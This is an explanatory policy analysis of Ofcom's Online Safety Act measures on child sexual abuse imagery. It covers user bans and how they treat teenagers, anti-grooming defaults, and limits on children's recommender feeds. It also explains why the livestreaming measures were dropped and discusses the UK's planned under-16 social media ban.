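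Other descriptions of the measure's scope are broader. The *Cyprus Mail* listed social media platforms, file-sharing services, pornography sites and "other online services", and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport referred to services in scope of the Act. The 2025 proposal covered all user-to-user services, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency summarising a report in *The Telegraph*. Several large platforms already imposed lifetime bans for sharing illegal images of children, so the measure will probably affect smaller services most.

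Ofcom did not announce a separate standard of proof for bans, so the starting point is the Act's "reasonable grounds" test for illegal content. Under section 192, a provider must have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including any required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to think that a defence would succeed. A near-exact match with a listed image is strong evidence that the picture is illegal, but weaker evidence of who posted it and why. Someone else may have taken over the account, or the user may have reposted the picture in outrage, hoping that others could identify the abuser. Reposting it is still illegal, but a company might reasonably treat that user differently from someone who collects such images.

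On an encrypted app, the evidence will mostly have to come from users' reports and publicly visible information. Hannah Swirsky of the IWF said she was pleased that services would be responsible for "acting on available information" about illegal sharing in encrypted environments.

Ofcom did not say in its announcement how long bans should last. It proposed permanent bans in 2025, and Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom said in November that platforms should shut perpetrators out "for good", according to LBC. That suggests Ofcom still has permanent bans in mind, at least for adults.

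Providers should also stop banned users from returning, according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law. The methods under discussion in 2025 included tracking internet addresses and verifying identity. An internet address is a poor way to recognise a person because a whole household or school may share one, and blocking it would shut out people who had done nothing wrong. Identity checks are more reliable, but the company has to check everyone who signs up. Both methods require the company to keep a record of the people it has banned. For a permanent ban, it must indefinitely keep personal data linked to an accusation of child abuse, so any mistake stays on record unless it is corrected.

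Under the 2025 proposal, a company with several platforms would have had to ban an offender from all of them. Mediafax gave the example of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ofcom did not mention this requirement in its November announcement. A ban across platforms makes sense, because someone who grooms children on Instagram is also a danger to them on Facebook. But it also makes mistakes more harmful. The father whom Google wrongly accused lost his email and family pictures as well as the service that had flagged him.

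Section 21 of the Act requires providers to operate a complaints procedure for users they have warned, suspended or banned over content they consider illegal, and to take appropriate action on complaints. The existing Codes recommend that a provider that reverses its decision should restore the user's position as far as possible. This requires the account's contents, so companies should not delete them before the appeal is over.

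This system's weakness is that the company hears appeals against its own decisions. Ofcom does not rule on individual complaints, though it can act against a provider whose procedure is inadequate. Users can sue for breach of contract if a company bans them in violation of its own terms, but few would pay a lawyer to recover a social media account.

A separate measure covers users who share or upload illegal content of any kind. Murray described it as having "proportionate and effective policies" for sanctions, and said it also covers content harmful to children, some of which is legal. Under this measure the company can choose the penalty, whereas Ofcom has already set the penalty for CSEA content. The company might warn someone who unknowingly shared a fraudulent advertisement and suspend someone who keeps posting such advertisements.

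### Teenagers who share intimate images

Sexual images of anyone under 18 are illegal, even if the person pictured took them. Two 17-year-olds may legally have sex, but they generally commit a crime if they send each other nude pictures of themselves. A ban on everyone who shares CSEA content could therefore affect teenagers who have harmed nobody, including some who are victims. In 2025 Ofcom acknowledged that deciding whether to apply the ban to children was particularly difficult.

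The table shows four versions of the problem.

| What happened | Did the person pictured agree? | Effect of an automatic ban |
|---|---|---|
| A girl sends a picture of herself because someone is blackmailing her | No | Punishes the victim |
| Two 17-year-olds send each other pictures | Yes | Punishes both, although neither complained |
| A boy forwards a classmate's picture to his friends | No | Stops him from sharing it again on that service |
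| A boy makes a fake nude of a classmate with AI and posts it | No | Stops him from posting it or new ones on that service |

Software that examines only the picture cannot tell these cases apart. A moderator would need to know who is in the picture, who first sent it and whether anyone had threatened them. Even sharing an image in a small group chat could have led to a ban under the 2025 proposals, according to Mediafax.

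Ofcom considered setting up a process for children or assessing each case individually. It said it did not want to punish children who had been manipulated or were in consensual relationships, but it also said wider sharing could seriously affect victims.

Leniency is easiest to justify for the girl in the first row. If she expects to lose her account, her contacts and perhaps her accounts on the company's other apps, she has a reason not to report the blackmail. The blackmailer can also use the prospect of a ban to frighten her. The authorities do not usually prosecute children who are victims or who shared images without any abuse being involved, so a company that banned such a child for life would be punishing her more severely than the state does.

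One argument against treating children more leniently is that a picture forwarded by a 15-year-old can do as much harm as one forwarded by an adult. More than half of the 13- to 15-year-olds who had sent intimate images of themselves said the pictures had reached someone other than the intended recipient, according to Snapchat figures cited by Mediafax. Leniency might also encourage adults to pose as teenagers to escape a ban. Reliable age checks would make this less likely, because companies would no longer have to take users' word for their age.

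A boy who shares an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate should be treated like one who forwards a real image, because the classmate agreed to neither the picture nor its distribution. He may think it is a prank and not know that a realistic fake is as illegal as a photograph. The service should therefore explain the law to him and perhaps shorten the ban, but it should not let him keep posting. The 2025 proposals expressly covered AI-generated abuse images.

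Ofcom's November announcement refers only to "users", and neither it nor Murray's statement mentions an exemption or procedure for under-18s. Unless the Code makes an exception, a provider that wanted to avoid banning a coerced child would have to use the Act's alternative route, record its reasons and give up the certainty of the safe harbour. That would be a bad result, because a ban, the harshest response, would be the safest choice legally. A better rule would depend on whether the person in the picture freely agreed to its being shared, with no ban for a child who was coerced and a temporary ban for a child who passes on someone else's picture for the first time.

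The government plans to go further and stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images at all. On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announced legislation to require protections on devices, and said that apps used by children would have to block nudity too. This would prevent many of the cases in the table, but it is technically demanding. Mondaq (2026) reports that the trade body techUK raised unanswered questions about how devices would define nudity and avoid false positives. *New Scientist* noted that about 10% of Apple devices worldwide cannot run the software that Apple's existing detection features need.

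### Keeping strangers away from children

Grooming often begins with a message from someone the child does not know. Since March 2025 the Codes have recommended safer default settings for children on services with a high risk of grooming, and on large services with a medium risk. The service should not suggest a child's account to other users as a connection, or suggest new connections to the child. It should hide the child's location and list of connections. People who are not connected to the child should not be able to send the child direct messages. Children can change these settings, but the service should first tell them about the risks.

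These defaults protect only the children a service recognises as children. The first Codes relied on each service's existing method of working out users' ages. On many services, users simply typed in a date of birth, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 got an adult's settings. Mondaq reports that the ICO has publicly warned that relying on users to declare their own age creates a significant risk for children.

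In November Ofcom gave providers two ways to close this gap. They can apply the protections to everyone, or they can use highly effective age assurance to find out which accounts need them. A hobby forum could turn off direct messages from strangers for all its users without asking their ages. A dating app exists to let strangers message each other, so it would have to check ages instead. Acceptable methods include matching a face to a photo ID and estimating age from a picture of the face.

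If the software mistakes a child for an adult, the child is exposed to strangers. This is more serious than mistaking an adult for a child, because the adult only loses some messages until they prove their age. A company should therefore treat users as children when their age is in doubt, and offer them another way to prove it.

Large companies had been slow to adopt even the existing recommendations. In May 2026, more than a year after the duties took effect, Snap committed to introducing all of Ofcom's recommended measures against grooming, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Snap promised to block adult strangers by default from contacting children and to introduce stronger age checks for British users over the summer. Roblox said it would expand parental controls over direct chat, and Meta promised more privacy settings for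 teenagers' accounts and detection tools that use AI.

Unlike the detection measures, these defaults can prevent an image from being made, because a groomer who cannot contact a child cannot persuade or blackmail the child into sending one. The defaults may also make it harder for strangers to find pictures of children to alter with AI.

They do much less against people the child already knows, such as relatives and classmates, or strangers whose friend requests the child accepts. Other tools are needed once contact has been made. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2025), published that April, proposed that more small services used by children should let people block or mute accounts and turn off comments. Ofcom did not list this among its main decisions in November 2026.

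### Suspected illegal content in children's feeds

A recommender system chooses which posts to show a user, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. It can show a child an illegal post from an unfamiliar account before a moderator has looked at the post.

The November measure is meant to protect children from suspected illegal content while the platform assesses it. If several users reported a video as illegal, for example, the platform would keep it out of children's feeds until a moderator had reviewed it. The platform would then remove the video if it was illegal or allow it to be recommended again if it was not. LBC reported that the measure applies to "certain platforms".

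In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms should not recommend material to any user if there were signs it might be illegal, unless they had reviewed it. The announced measure concerns children's feeds, so adults may still receive recommendations for content under review.

A platform can reasonably act on weaker evidence here than it would need for a ban, because a lawful post wrongly suspected loses some of its young audience for a few hours, or longer if moderators are slow. That could still matter for news or political posts, which people might report in bad faith to limit their reach. Limiting the measure to children reduces this danger but leaves adults more exposed to illegal posts.

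The measure does little directly against grooming, because it governs what children see, not which adults see children's posts. An adult's feed could still be full of children's videos. The measure also affects the supply of abuse images only indirectly. It can keep children from coming across such images by accident and reduce the audience for illegal posts, but it cannot prevent anyone from making the images.

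### Why Ofcom dropped its livestreaming measures

An adult watching a child's livestream can influence what the child does in real time. Ofcom warned in 2025 that children risked being groomed, or coerced into sexual acts or self-harm, while livestreaming. It proposed that services prevent people from commenting on, reacting to or recording children's livestreams, or sending gifts during them.

Each restriction addressed a different risk. Viewers can use comments and reactions to make requests and encourage the child. Virtual gifts can serve as payment because they often cost real money. Recording turns what a few people watched into a file that can circulate for years, so the recording ban was the restriction most directly relevant to the supply of CSAM, though a platform can only disable recording within its own app.

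In November Ofcom dropped these measures because of the planned social media ban for under-16s. A rule about who may comment on a 13-year-old's livestream has little purpose if the child cannot have an account.

SCL reports that critics said Ofcom should use all its tools. Ofcom answered that the ban would be important in protecting children from abuse and exploitation, and said it would be ready to enforce the ban as soon as it took effect.

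That is a reasonable answer for under-16s on the big social networks if the ban arrives on time. The dropped measures could not have taken effect before early 2027, so these children would lose a few months of protection at most. The measures also would not have done much for children who get past the age checks, because services would not apply a child's restrictions to accounts they have classed as adult.

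The answer is weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will still be able to livestream and are just as protected by the law on sexual images. It is also incomplete for younger children on services outside the ban. According to Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026), the government plans to restrict harmful functions by default for 16- and 17-year-olds and to remove under-16s' access to such functions on other services, including games. If livestreaming counts as a harmful function, these rules could do more than Ofcom's measures would have. But Ofcom has given up specific safeguards for rules that the government has not finished and that are not yet in force.

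### The ban on social media for under-16s

The government announced the ban on 15 June 2026 after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses, according to a letter to Ofcom from Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. The ban follows Australia's example and targets user-to-user services that "enable social interaction" and let users post material, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). The *Cyprus Mail* named TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X among the platforms affected.

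The ban needs further legislation before it can take effect. In September Nandy told MPs that the government was on track to lay the first regulations by the end of the year and bring the ban into force in spring 2027. She also wanted to go "somewhat further" than the initial proposals. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reported that the government planned to put the necessary changes to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 before Parliament in December and pass them before Christmas. In mid-November the government still planned to start the ban in spring 2027.

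Platforms will have to check whether users are at least 16, but existing checks are designed to separate children from adults at 18. Ofcom was due to publish an assessment in October of how well those checks could work at 16. Few 15-year-olds have a driving licence or a credit card, so services may rely more on estimating age from faces.

If the errors of age-estimation software follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, a platform that admits everyone who appears to be at least 16 would let in about 25% of children who have just turned 15. If it admitted only people who appear to be at least 18 and asked the rest for other proof of age, about 2% of those 15-year-olds would get in without that proof. But about 91% of people who have just turned 16 would also need other proof, although they are entitled to an account.

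The grooming measures will still matter after the ban, because 16- and 17-year-olds remain children under the Online Safety Act. A social network will need to keep younger users out. It will also need to identify which of its remaining users are under 18, unless it gives everyone the protections against strangers. Ofcom has told companies that their existing duties apply in the meantime.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticised the "often rushed moving of the goalposts" in online safety policy, and the timetable for the ban partly supports that complaint. Parliament would have only a few weeks to consider the legislation, and platforms only a few months to prepare. If the ban is late, Ofcom may not be able to revive its livestreaming measures quickly. Ofcom took more than 16 months to get from the June 2025 consultation to a decision.
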